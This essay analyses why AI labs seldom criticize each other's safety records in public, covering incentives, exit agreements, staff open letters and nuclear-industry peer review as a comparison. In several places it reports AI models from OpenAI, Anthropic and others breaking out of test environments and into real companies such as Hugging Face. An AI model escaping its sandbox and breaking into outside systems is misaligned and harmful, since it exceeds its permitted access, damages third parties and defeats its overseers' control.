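Accusing a lab of being careless with bioweapons risks might well make people more afraid of AI, whereas a painkiller ad probably doesn't scare people away from painkillers. So if Anthropic criticized OpenAI's safety, Google might gain some of OpenAI's customers, as Advil did with Tylenol's, or it might lose some of its own. Google would be better off leaving the criticism to Anthropic in the first case, and would prefer no criticism at all in the second.

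### A worked example

Suppose that Alder, one of the invented labs, is deciding whether to criticize a competitor. If money is its only concern, it should speak when

*G* > *L* + *p* × *R*

where *G* is what it earns from customers it wins, *L* is what it loses because people trust the whole industry less, *p* is the chance that the competitor retaliates, and *R* is what retaliation would cost. The table applies this to two possible targets. Birch is about as large and as careful as Alder. Dogwood is smaller and has a much worse safety record. All the numbers are made up, and for simplicity they treat revenue as profit. Alder's own revenue is $10 billion a year.

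| | Criticizing Birch | Criticizing Dogwood |
|---|---|---|
| Target's yearly revenue | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| Revenue the target loses | 2%, or $200 million | 10%, or $200 million |
| Part that goes to Alder (*G*) | 60%, or $120 million | 30%, or $60 million |
| Alder's loss from lower trust in AI (*L*) | 1% of its revenue, or $100 million | 0.1% of its revenue, or $10 million |
| Expected cost of retaliation (*p* × *R*) | 50% of $160 million, or $80 million | 20% of $50 million, or $10 million |
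| Result for Alder | Loses $60 million | Gains $40 million |

Criticizing Birch wins Alder twice as much revenue as criticizing Dogwood, but Alder still does better to criticize only Dogwood. Alder's customers see Birch as a similar company, so criticism of Birch makes them wonder about Alder too. Few of them would have considered using Dogwood, and its failings don't make them doubt Alder. Birch can also criticize Alder's record in return, and people will listen. Dogwood can try the same, but its own record will make it hard to persuade anyone.

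Alder would come out $20 million ahead by criticizing Birch if Birch didn't retaliate, but the threat of retaliation makes the criticism unprofitable. Two labs that expect each other to retaliate can therefore both stay quiet without any agreement. If Alder could persuade its customers that its methods really were different from Birch's, and cut the loss of trust from 1 percent to 0.3 percent, it would gain $10 million even with the threat of retaliation.

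The result also depends on the critic's size. Suppose Alder earned only $1 billion a year and the Birch case was otherwise unchanged. A 1 percent loss would then be $10 million, and criticism would bring a net gain of $30 million. Even if trouble at a large company hurts small competitors more, as Borah and Tellis found with cars, Alder would have to lose 4 percent of its revenue before silence became the better choice. So small labs should be the most willing to criticize large ones.

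Evidence from AI only partly supports that. Anthropic attacked OpenAI's advertising in its Super Bowl commercials when ChatGPT had a far larger audience than Claude, but it did not attack OpenAI's safety tests. It may have chosen advertising because Claude carried no ads, so OpenAI could not make the same complaint about Anthropic, whereas both companies test their models for dangerous behavior and both have had failures.

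The model also leaves out any motive other than money. A lab that thinks a competitor is about to cause a disaster might speak up even if doing so loses it money, and researchers such as Boaz Barak and Samuel Marks were presumably not thinking about their employers' revenue when they spoke up.

### The "healthy alternative"

Anthropic compares itself with its rivals without criticizing their work in detail. According to the *Wall Street Journal* report carried by To Vima, people inside the company call its brand strategy the "healthy alternative". The idea goes back at least to 2020, when Amodei, in his last weeks at OpenAI, wrote a memo contrasting "market companies", which expect to do good by selling useful products, with "public-good companies", which study the dangers and opportunities of advanced AI. He thought the ideal mix was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market.

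When Anthropic claims in general terms to be safer than other labs, it makes every competitor look worse without giving any of them a specific accusation to deny. The claim also makes Anthropic's own failures more damaging, since customers who chose the company for its safety have more reason to leave if they think it has misled them.

The Pentagon dispute, which came to a head on February 27, 2026, showed that some users will switch companies over ethics. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported estimates from the market research firm Sensor Tower:

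- US users removed ChatGPT from their phones almost four times as often on February 28 as on the day before, an increase of 295 percent.
- US downloads of Claude rose 37 percent on February 27 and another 51 percent the next day.
- On March 2 Claude had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that more than a million people a day signed up for Claude that week. Claude became the top AI app in Apple's App Store in more than 20 countries.

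These figures make the shift look larger than it was. Removals of ChatGPT rose sharply, but it had only 2 percent fewer daily US users on March 1 than a week earlier. Its worldwide mobile audience was still 60 times Claude's. The dispute was also only one reason for Claude's success. Claude had ranked 131st among free apps in Apple's US store on January 30 and spent most of February in the top 20, according to Digiday. The Super Bowl commercials appeared during that climb. Lee adds that Claude had recently gained a feature for importing a user's history from another chatbot, which made switching easier. Downloads of Google's Gemini also rose faster than usual, although Google had no part in the dispute.

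Anthropic also didn't win these users by criticizing OpenAI, since Amodei's memo about OpenAI leaked on March 4, after Claude had reached first place. By then, people had seen Anthropic refuse a government demand and lose a contract over it, and users on social media had urged each other to drop ChatGPT. Anthropic also lost large partnerships with defense contractors because of the refusal, Fortune reported. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) called the long-term effect on its business unclear. The episode is better evidence that a lab can attract customers by making a visible decision that loses it business than that it can attract them by accusing a rival.

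### Records that invite a reply

When Toyota recalled cars with sticking accelerator pedals in 2010, General Motors offered incentives to Toyota owners who switched, and its marketing chief talked about safety and peace of mind. Fang and colleagues note that some of the brands GM then heavily advertised used the same pedal.

The largest AI labs are in a similar position. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that four of them have backed away from their promises to pause, which reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called "moving the goalposts". None of the four can therefore easily attack another for doing so. OpenAI and Anthropic also can't easily criticize each other over the break-ins by their models, because both have had them.

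Anthropic has other weak points that a competitor could cite in response to an attack. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of them that Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, published in October 2026. Besides the abandoned promise to pause, Calvin pointed out that Anthropic was the first company to add a weaker "compliance framework" with no binding rules on how it uses its models internally. Anthropic had also told Congress that the break-ins by its models came from a misconfiguration and were not evidence of misaligned goals, a statement it later walked back.

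Stock offerings make criticizing a rival riskier. To Vima reported in 2026 that investors valued both OpenAI and Anthropic at more than $300 billion and that both were hurrying to go public. At that value, a loss of confidence in AI that took 1 percent off a lab's worth would cost its owners $3 billion, which is hard to recover by winning over a few of a rival's customers. Stock offerings could instead encourage criticism if investors expected one or two labs to dominate the market, since a successful attack on the main competitor would then be worth much more. But the lab would still be putting a lot of its investors' money at risk shortly before asking investors for more.

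Fear of retaliation explains more of the record than fear for the industry's reputation does. Amodei told listeners that DeepSeek's popular chatbot would help with bioweapons, which he would have had good reason not to say if labs were mainly protecting the public's trust in AI. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had a weak safety record, and many Americans probably saw it as different from domestic labs, much as buyers distinguished Toyota from Chrysler. Altman also seems to have worried little about the industry's standing when he said on stage that neither company really knew what the other was doing.

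A lab that criticizes a rival may fear that the rival will retaliate and that the criticism will damage its own reputation too. These fears are hard to separate because the rivals most able to retaliate are also the ones the public is most likely to confuse with the critic.

### The "race to the top"

Anthropic has its own reason not to attack competitors. It hopes to change them by example, which Amodei calls the "race to the top". The idea is that if one leading lab shows it can build safe models and still succeed, customers, employees and lawmakers will start to expect the same from other labs, which will have to follow. In his reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, Amodei wrote that by showing how to build AI responsibly, "we can raise the bar for the entire industry". He added that this works far better when the company setting the example is at the frontier, which is his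 answer to people who ask why a company so worried about AI builds it so quickly.

Amodei listed things Anthropic had done in the past year that he said were costly to it and good for safety. They included:

- supporting California's law on frontier models when regulation was unpopular;
- putting strict filters on biological questions;
- delaying the release of its Mythos model;
- refusing the Pentagon's terms; and
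- declining to sell to companies based in China.

He thought these sacrifices far outweighed Calvin's criticisms, though he accepted that some of the things Calvin listed were mistakes. He defended the changes to the safety framework as necessary for flexibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the sacrifices were real but thought that in several cases other considerations had forced Anthropic to make them.

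There is some evidence that labs copy each other's good practices. Anthropic published one of the first safety frameworks, and other companies followed. Its example was only one influence, though, since new laws and governments' requests for such commitments at a summit also encouraged companies to write frameworks. Rivals may find it easier to adopt an idea from a company that hasn't recently criticized them.

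The retreat from promises to pause fits the theory less well. Labs can copy a rival's weaker safety practices as easily as its stronger ones, and when Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause, other labs had less reason to keep theirs.

An example is also easy to ignore if nobody points out who has failed to follow it. Suppose Alder starts letting outside experts inspect how it monitors its internal models, and Birch doesn't. Most of Birch's customers will never hear about the inspections, so Birch loses nothing. If Alder says publicly that Birch has refused to allow them, reporters and large customers can ask Birch why. Alder could do this without calling Birch reckless, by publishing a list of labs and their practices, with sources that anyone can check, and including the practices on which Alder itself falls short. Birch would have less to complain about than if Alder had attacked it,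 but might still have to explain itself.

Amodei's reply to Calvin suggests that he values such pressure when it comes from outside the industry. He thanked Calvin and wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size weren't "harshly criticized basically every day". He called this criticism a healthy check on corporate power and said the public benefits from having people whose job is to scrutinize AI companies. He did not say whether competitors should do some of the scrutinizing.

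## How do shared staff and personal ties affect what labs say?

Contracts have stopped some former lab employees from criticizing the companies they left. This is the only well-documented way that movement between labs keeps people quiet. Researchers may also go easy on a rival because they have friends there or might want to work there. This is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it. OpenAI and Anthropic are evidence against the simplest version of the idea, because they have shared many employees and their leaders still strongly dislike each other.

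### Reasons to hold back and reasons to speak

Imagine two labs, Alder and Birch. A researcher at Alder reads Birch's latest system card and thinks the tests for bioweapons risks were careless. She has a reason not to say so publicly, because if she ever leaves Alder, Birch is one of the few companies that could offer her similar work at a similar salary, and her interviewer there may have approved those tests. Alder also has a reason to discourage her from posting her criticism, since it would like to hire Birch's researchers.

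Lab employees may also know the people they would be criticizing. John Schulman, now chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, co-founded OpenAI and later worked at Anthropic. Tomek Korbak worked at Anthropic before he joined OpenAI. He and two people who later became his OpenAI colleagues, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, started a position paper by researchers from across the industry on monitoring the reasoning that models write down. At OpenAI, Balesni then worked on joint commitments that several companies would make to keep that reasoning useful for monitoring. Someone who needs a rival's agreement on a project like this has a good reason not to embarrass the rival in public.

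OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni in the autumn of 2026. They told the company's oversight bodies, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They denied leaking to the press and said they had followed the rules on contact with outsiders as they understood them. This is one side of a dispute, but it points to a problem with attributing silence to friendship. A researcher who says nothing about a competitor may be protecting friends there or may fear her own employer, and an outsider can't tell which.

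Changing jobs can also lead researchers to criticize the lab they left. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was between jobs at the time, so this wasn't criticism from a rival lab, but it evidently didn't stop Anthropic from hiring him that same month. Career incentives alone do not predict silence, because criticizing one lab may hurt a researcher's chances of working there but make her more attractive to a rival.

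### Who moves where

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) produced the best-known figures on movement between labs, using software that tracks more than 650 million professionals and 80 million organizations. It found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. The ratio between Google DeepMind and Anthropic was almost eleven to one in Anthropic's favor (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic's retention rate was 80 percent, against 78 percent at Google DeepMind and 67 percent at OpenAI.

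These ratios don't show how many people moved. Eight to one could mean 40 people against 5 or 400 against 50. Such databases also tend to rely on what people publish about their own careers, so they can miss researchers who change jobs without posting about it.

The competition for researchers continued in 2026. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) described researchers swapping between rival labs "at dizzying speed" and reported new data on DeepMind's loss of talent. By contrast, SignalFire (2026) put overall tech hiring at 75 percent of its pre-pandemic level.

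This lopsided movement of staff should have given Anthropic more inside knowledge of OpenAI than OpenAI has of Anthropic. That makes Altman's remark in November that Anthropic's people "don't really know what we're doing" a little surprising, though he may well have been right about current work. A researcher's knowledge of a former employer goes out of date within months, and she usually can't lawfully share its secrets.

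Amodei's criticism of DeepSeek fits the idea that shared staff makes labs gentler with each other, because DeepSeek recruits mainly in China and so probably shares few staff with Anthropic. The criticism of xAI fits less well. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized its release of Grok 4 even though several of its founders had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic have been milder about each other's safety tests than about xAI's, which shared staff could explain, but so could fear of retaliation.

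### Promises not to criticize a former employer

A non-disparagement agreement stops the people best placed to compare two labs from criticizing their former employer. If an engineer signs one when leaving a lab for a rival, the rival gains someone who knows the first lab's weaknesses but can't mention them.

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. The agreement also barred those who signed from disclosing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, expected to lose equity that made up most of his family's wealth.

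Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's equity and was embarrassed by it. Within days OpenAI removed the non-disparagement promise from its standard exit papers and said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity. It also released former employees from their existing promises, except where "the non-disparagement provision was mutual".

Anthropic faced similar questions a few weeks later, after a post on the forum LessWrong alleged that it had also asked employees to sign secret agreements. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said that Anthropic was removing the terms from its standard agreements and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns,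 and that everyone who had signed was now free to say so. One former employee responded that their agreement had explicitly forbidden any mention of its existence or terms, and that Anthropic had since released them from it.

OpenAI's agreement was harsher because people who refused it risked losing something they already owned, while someone who refused Anthropic's would presumably have lost only the severance offer. Either agreement could have the same effect on what the public heard, though, since anyone who signed could not criticize the company or explain their silence.

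Neither company's change gives former employees a legal right to criticize it. California now bars frontier developers from using contracts to stop certain safety staff from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities, but the law does not cover posts on social media. Companies can still often buy a broad promise of silence from a departing researcher.

Confidentiality agreements are a separate obstacle. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that such agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risks. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the signatories gave few details. Confidentiality agreements forbid disclosing private facts, even without criticism, whereas non-disparagement agreements forbid criticism even when it rests on public facts. If Birch releases an engineer from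 a non-disparagement agreement, the engineer can call Birch's monitoring poor but may still be barred from explaining why.

In 2024, OpenAI released many former employees from these promises at about the same time, including some who had gone to competitors. If the promises had been holding back a lot of criticism, more should have appeared in the following months, but nobody seems to have counted. The two researchers who criticized xAI in 2025 had never worked there, so their posts don't help show how much the promises mattered.

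### The "divorce" of 2020

OpenAI's exception for mutual agreements may have been meant for Anthropic's founders. In September 2026 *The Atlantic* published an account of their departure by Kevin Roose, who had interviewed more than 150 people. The founders called the negotiations "the Divorce". Before they left, Dario Amodei had asked OpenAI to give his safety team the power to stop product releases, and OpenAI had refused.

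According to two Chinese summaries of Roose's article, OpenAI gave Anthropic's founders a few weeks to invite colleagues to join them. A contract then barred Anthropic from recruiting OpenAI's staff for a year, though the two companies now share a labor market.

According to 龙, in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, both sides signed an agreement not to speak badly of each other in public, but 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026) reports only that they discussed the question, not what they decided. The companies' statements in 2024 make an agreement more likely. OpenAI kept its mutual agreements in force, and McCandlish said Anthropic would honor its obligations under "mutual agreements", though neither company named the people involved. The promise not to criticize is therefore probable but not established, whereas the hiring limits are fairly well supported.

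If the founders and OpenAI did make that promise, it is the only known one between people who later ran competing labs. It might help explain why Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials and Amodei's DealBook remarks did not name OpenAI, and why his harshest known words about the company were in private messages. However, Altman has attacked Anthropic by name, which suggests the promise expired, covered less than 龙's summary implies, or no longer worries anyone.

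Amodei's restraint could also come from ordinary caution. Both summaries report that he called Altman and OpenAI "evil" in internal messages, and that during OpenAI's boardroom crisis in 2023 an Anthropic communications executive asked him to delete the remarks in case they leaked.

Amodei also left OpenAI with firsthand knowledge of a disputed safety decision about which customers got early access to GPT-3. During testing, he asked Altman which customers the company had approved. He received a list and later found a longer one, which made him suspect that management had bypassed the approval process. He is not known to have complained publicly at the time. A contract may have prevented him, or he may not have wanted to start a new company with a public fight.

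龙 reports that Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who both used to work at OpenAI, still despise its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. Some people at OpenAI regard the Amodeis as power-hungry hypocrites. Personal ties evidently affect how lab leaders talk about each other, but in this case they seem to have led to insults about character more often than to silence or detailed criticism of safety work.

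### Two letters across company lines

Rank-and-file employees have been friendlier to their counterparts at other labs. In late February 2026, as the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on military use, staff at Google and OpenAI began signing an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" and refuse to let the military use the companies' models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

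Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* counted more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. About half the signatories did not share their names publicly, but the organizers had verified that all of them were current employees. The organizers said they themselves had no ties to any AI company. By February 28, the letter had 573 signatures from Google and 93 from OpenAI, according to *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). The total was almost 900 by March 10, when Fortune (2026) reported that employees of both companies were also supporting Anthropic in court, in a personal capacity.

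To explain their purpose, the signatories wrote that the government was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", and that this would work only if nobody knew where the others stood (quoted in Reece, 2026). They were supporting a rival while criticizing the Pentagon and, if their own bosses gave in, those bosses too. Employees can put pressure on their own employer by supporting a competitor's safeguards, without criticizing any other lab. Complaints from staff were one reason OpenAI tightened the language of its Pentagon contract a few days later.

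The second letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. In the letter, which thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

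A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, captured on the first day had 1,134 signatories:

| Employer | Signatories on July 28, 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

The number of signatories passed 1,200 within a day, according to Fortune (2026), and Korbak and colleagues reported 394 from OpenAI by the autumn. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. Of the first-day signatories, 267 (24 percent) were anonymous, compared with about half for the earlier letter. Employees presumably find it easier to sign by name when their boss has signed too. The earlier letter, in February, had asked the signatories' bosses to refuse a powerful customer.

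Seventy people added comments, and most of those who assigned blame blamed the AI race. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that the pace of AI "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety". It would have been criticism of a rival if he had named Google, but his statement also covers Anthropic, so it is hard to dismiss as an attack on competitors or as a way to avoid blaming his employer. Swante Scholz of Google went further and worried that "my company" was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely.

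In a rare comment on another company's failure, Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, called the "model breakout from OpenAI that hacked Huggingface" an undeniable warning sign that "we aren't yet prepared" for such systems. But by saying "we", he presented the problem as one everyone shares, and he did not say what OpenAI should have done differently.

"Pacing the Frontier" was both a show of solidarity and a way to criticize every lab without singling one out. The signatories were in effect telling the public that competition makes it hard for any lab to be careful enough. That is a serious charge coming from people who work at the labs, but no particular company has to answer it. A regulator who read all 70 comments would learn a lot about what researchers fear, but very little about which lab's tests are worst.

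It is also unclear whether friendship influenced the signers much, since researchers who had never met could have signed for the same reasons. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, gave one such reason when he wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at labs in the US and China see that the others also want to slow down.

### A comparison by someone who had worked at both

Jacob Coxon signed "Pacing the Frontier" as an Anthropic employee, and he was much more specific when he resigned on September 7. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X. He said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed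 no rival would act as responsibly as they would (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

The post drew 159 million views, according to Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*. (Personal ties reach the press too. Newton's column opens with the disclosure that his fiancé works at Anthropic.)

Coxon's career let him make a comparison that few people could, and he did not simply favor his more recent employer. But he compared the companies' attitudes, not which one ran better tests or monitored its models more carefully, and outsiders have no good way to check how deeply a company's staff have absorbed an idea. He had also left both companies by then, so his post is evidence that people who have worked at two labs may speak publicly about them, but not that they will while still employed at one.

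Two current Anthropic employees responded publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that Coxon was right about how seriously the staff take the danger, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, pointed to models "from multiple developers" that had recently broken out of test environments and into real companies. He had named xAI when he criticized Grok 4 a year earlier, but in this remark he did not name Anthropic or OpenAI, which were among the developers involved.

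At least some Anthropic researchers felt able to say alarming things about their own company in public, so fear of their employer is a less convincing explanation for their silence about OpenAI's tests. They might have wanted to spare former colleagues, or they might have thought it unfair to single out OpenAI for a failure that Anthropic shared.

### When distrust gets in the way of cooperation

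Shaya Zarkesh, who worked at Anthropic from October 2024 to late summer 2026 and came to lead a research infrastructure team, thinks the company has too little sympathy for its rivals. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (November 2026, updated December 1), he argues that Anthropic has an incentive to think the worst of them. The company justifies building ever more powerful models largely by saying that it doesn't trust others to lead, and its staff would find it harder to defend their own speed on safety grounds if they thought better of OpenAI. He believes individuals feel this pressure too, because altruistic people find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may be doing harm.

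Zarkesh worries that this distrust will block an agreement on slowing down. An agreement would require judgment calls, even with outside evaluators, and each lab would have to believe that the others were trying to keep to its spirit. His main example is OpenAI's recent decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and which labs normally guard closely. He called this "a true olive branch", since OpenAI couldn't be sure anyone would reciprocate. Amodei gave it a single sentence in an essay, which Zarkesh found dismissive, according to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026). Zarkesh urged Amodei and Altman to spend more time talking.

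He also thinks distrust undermines Amodei's "race to the top". EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) quotes his argument that it is hard to lead people by example after alienating them.

Zarkesh grants that OpenAI may favor a system based on perplexity because it would suit OpenAI, that the measure is only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do, and that Anthropic has made real sacrifices for safety. His claim that distrust leads to failed cooperation is the weaker part of his case. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 despite their leaders' mutual dislike. They later dropped a second round, but nobody has shown that distrust was the reason. A convenient belief can also be true, and Zarkesh accepts that Anthropic has historical reasons to distrust OpenAI.

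His change of mind is some evidence that contact makes people gentler. After leaving Anthropic, he had hundreds of conversations with employees of other labs, journalists and people in AI safety, and he came to see his earlier view of Altman as "far too cynical". But he had already begun to doubt Anthropic before he left, which may have made him more willing to think well of its rivals.

Despite the distrust that Zarkesh describes, Anthropic has not criticized OpenAI's safety work much in public, even after the Hugging Face breach. If Zarkesh is right, the distrust still makes cooperation harder, while regulators and customers rarely hear the reasons for it.

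## How do nuclear, aviation and chemical companies review each other?

Nuclear companies rarely criticize each other's safety in public, but their engineers spend weeks inspecting each other's plants, and their chief executives hear one another's grades. This has probably made American nuclear power safer. Airlines pool confidential reports and flight data, also with good results. The chemical industry's program had no outside inspections for its first 15 years, and its members did not cut pollution faster than other companies. So companies can stay silent in public and still review each other strictly in private, but only under conditions that AI labs mostly don't meet.

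### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", and in December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

The main history of what followed is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), based on well over a hundred interviews. Officials recalled that before the accident each utility had been an "island unto itself". Afterward they realized that each was "a hostage of each other licensee", as INPO's founding chairman put it, because a bad accident at one plant could close plants everywhere.

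US nuclear plant owners also had a financial reason to worry about each other's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, the owners of all US reactors must contribute. Devanney, a blogger who favors nuclear power, calls this a "suicide pact" and credits it with leading the industry to create INPO. Fear of losing public permission to operate was probably at least as important.

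The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gets its funding from the companies it inspects, and their executives sit on its board. Its budget was about $99 million in 2010. It matches the industry's salaries, which government agencies usually can't do, so it can hire people who know as much as the staff they inspect.

### Inside a plant review

INPO inspects each plant about every two years. A US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which wanted something similar for offshore drilling, described the process in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011). At that time 26 utilities ran 66 nuclear sites. A typical inspection team had about 20 people. A third were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. The review took five or six weeks:

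1. The team spent two weeks studying data that the plant had sent in advance.
2. It spent two weeks at the plant, watching people work and observing control-room crews as they handled emergencies in a simulator.
3. It spent a week comparing findings and writing the report.
4. It might spend another week going through the results with INPO's president.

Inspectors examine maintenance, engineering, training and how managers respond to bad news. They judge plants against standards that are often stricter than the law, and INPO discourages them from treating the standards as a checklist. The plant must submit a written plan for each problem, and the next team checks whether the plant carried it out.

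INPO also posts lessons from its inspections on a private website for the rest of the industry, without naming the plant. For example, a utility can learn that a certain pump tends to fail, but not which plant had the problem.

### Secret grades and the price of a bad one

INPO grades each plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (safety margin substantially reduced). At an annual conference, INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and tells them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 must immediately explain why. In 2011, about 40 percent of plants had a 1, most of the others had a 2, and no plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s. At the conference dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1, an honor that one former executive compared to winning an Academy Award.

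Members may not show INPO's reports to outsiders. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) adds that they may not use its information "to gain commercial advantage". A utility that learns a competitor runs a dangerous plant can press the competitor's chief executive about it, but can't tell customers. This rule is partly why the inspections work. Without it, a plant manager would have good reason to hide problems from an engineer whose employer might use those problems in its advertising.

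Besides embarrassing people, INPO can escalate when a utility ignores its findings. INPO's president can go to the utility's chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership. As of 2007, INPO had never needed to suspend a utility.

Suspension from INPO would be serious because of insurance. Most utilities insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a company they own jointly, which requires them to belong to INPO or arrange equivalent oversight. No utility has ever tried the alternative. The insurer's staff also read the grades at INPO's office, without taking copies, and charge higher premiums for plants with worse grades, so a poor review costs a utility money even if the public never hears about it.

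### Peach Bottom and the regulator

The best-known test of INPO's power was at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by Philadelphia Electric. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems, including workers asleep on the job. The company's response didn't satisfy INPO, which sent more inspectors and increasingly blunt letters. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down. When Philadelphia Electric then submitted a recovery plan, a panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned it as seriously flawed. Several of the company's top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

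Other utilities learned from Peach Bottom that INPO could help end an executive's career. But private pressure can be slow. More than two years passed between the first of these reports and the shutdown, and people who lived near the plant couldn't read INPO's warnings in the meantime. The NRC, not INPO, closed the plant, and without the NRC, Philadelphia Electric might have gone on sending unsatisfactory replies.

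INPO and the NRC share some information but work separately. INPO encourages plants to let the NRC read its reports on site, and it must make sure the NRC learns of any defect that the law requires to be reported. The NRC still does its own inspections, and in 1991 GAO, Congress's auditing agency, found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations instead. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, INPO persuaded some companies during its first 15 years to close plants or delay opening them until they had fixed particular problems.

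### How much safer did INPO make nuclear power?

American nuclear plants improved greatly after 1979. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63 percent of the electricity it could have and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91 percent, and most had no such shutdowns in a year. Workers' collective radiation exposure had fallen to about a seventh of its 1980s level.

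These are INPO's own figures, and they don't show how much of the improvement INPO caused. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by NEI, the industry's trade association, also credits the utilities, the NRC and changes in how it regulates. Every US nuclear utility has belonged to INPO since INPO began, so there are no nonmembers to compare them with. Still, INPO found real problems and got companies to fix them, and the oil spill commission recommended that oil companies create their own version.

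The system has also failed. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Years of inspections by INPO and the NRC had not prevented the damage. INPO later called it a "defining moment" for the industry and told every plant to study how Davis-Besse's managers had let it happen.

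The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group often critical of nuclear power, has said that INPO and the NRC did not inspect some plants skeptically enough. It also questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it. Outsiders can't easily tell, because they can't compare INPO's grades with what later went wrong at the plants.

INPO now monitors nuclear plants continuously as well as visiting them. Its head of industry strategy, Jeff Place, said in January 2026 that almost 70 percent of plants needed only its lowest level of attention, and that INPO wanted to raise that share to 90 percent by 2030 (Gallier (2026), *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*).

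### WANO and Fukushima

INPO's international counterpart, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), was founded in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster. Operators around the world joined, and teams from different countries began to review each other's plants. But WANO had less power than INPO because its four regional centers worked differently from one another, no single regulator backed it, and operators in different countries did not share the cost of an accident as American operators did.

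Tokyo Electric Power, which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, was a member of WANO. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the plant and cut its power, and three reactors melted down. WANO's reviews had concentrated on how well people ran their plants and paid much less attention to whether the plants could survive an extreme event. A review team could have found the Fukushima staff careful and well trained without checking whether the sea wall was high enough.

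That October, WANO's members agreed to review plants every four years instead of six, and to examine emergency plans, stored fuel and basic design features as well. The following year, Japan's utilities set up their own body modeled on INPO. These changes suggest the operators themselves thought the old reviews had been too narrow and too infrequent.

Japan's regulator had also been weak. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima accident was "man-made" and that regulators had been too close to Tokyo Electric. Unlike Peach Bottom's owner, Tokyo Electric did not face harsh reviewers or a regulator willing to close its plant.

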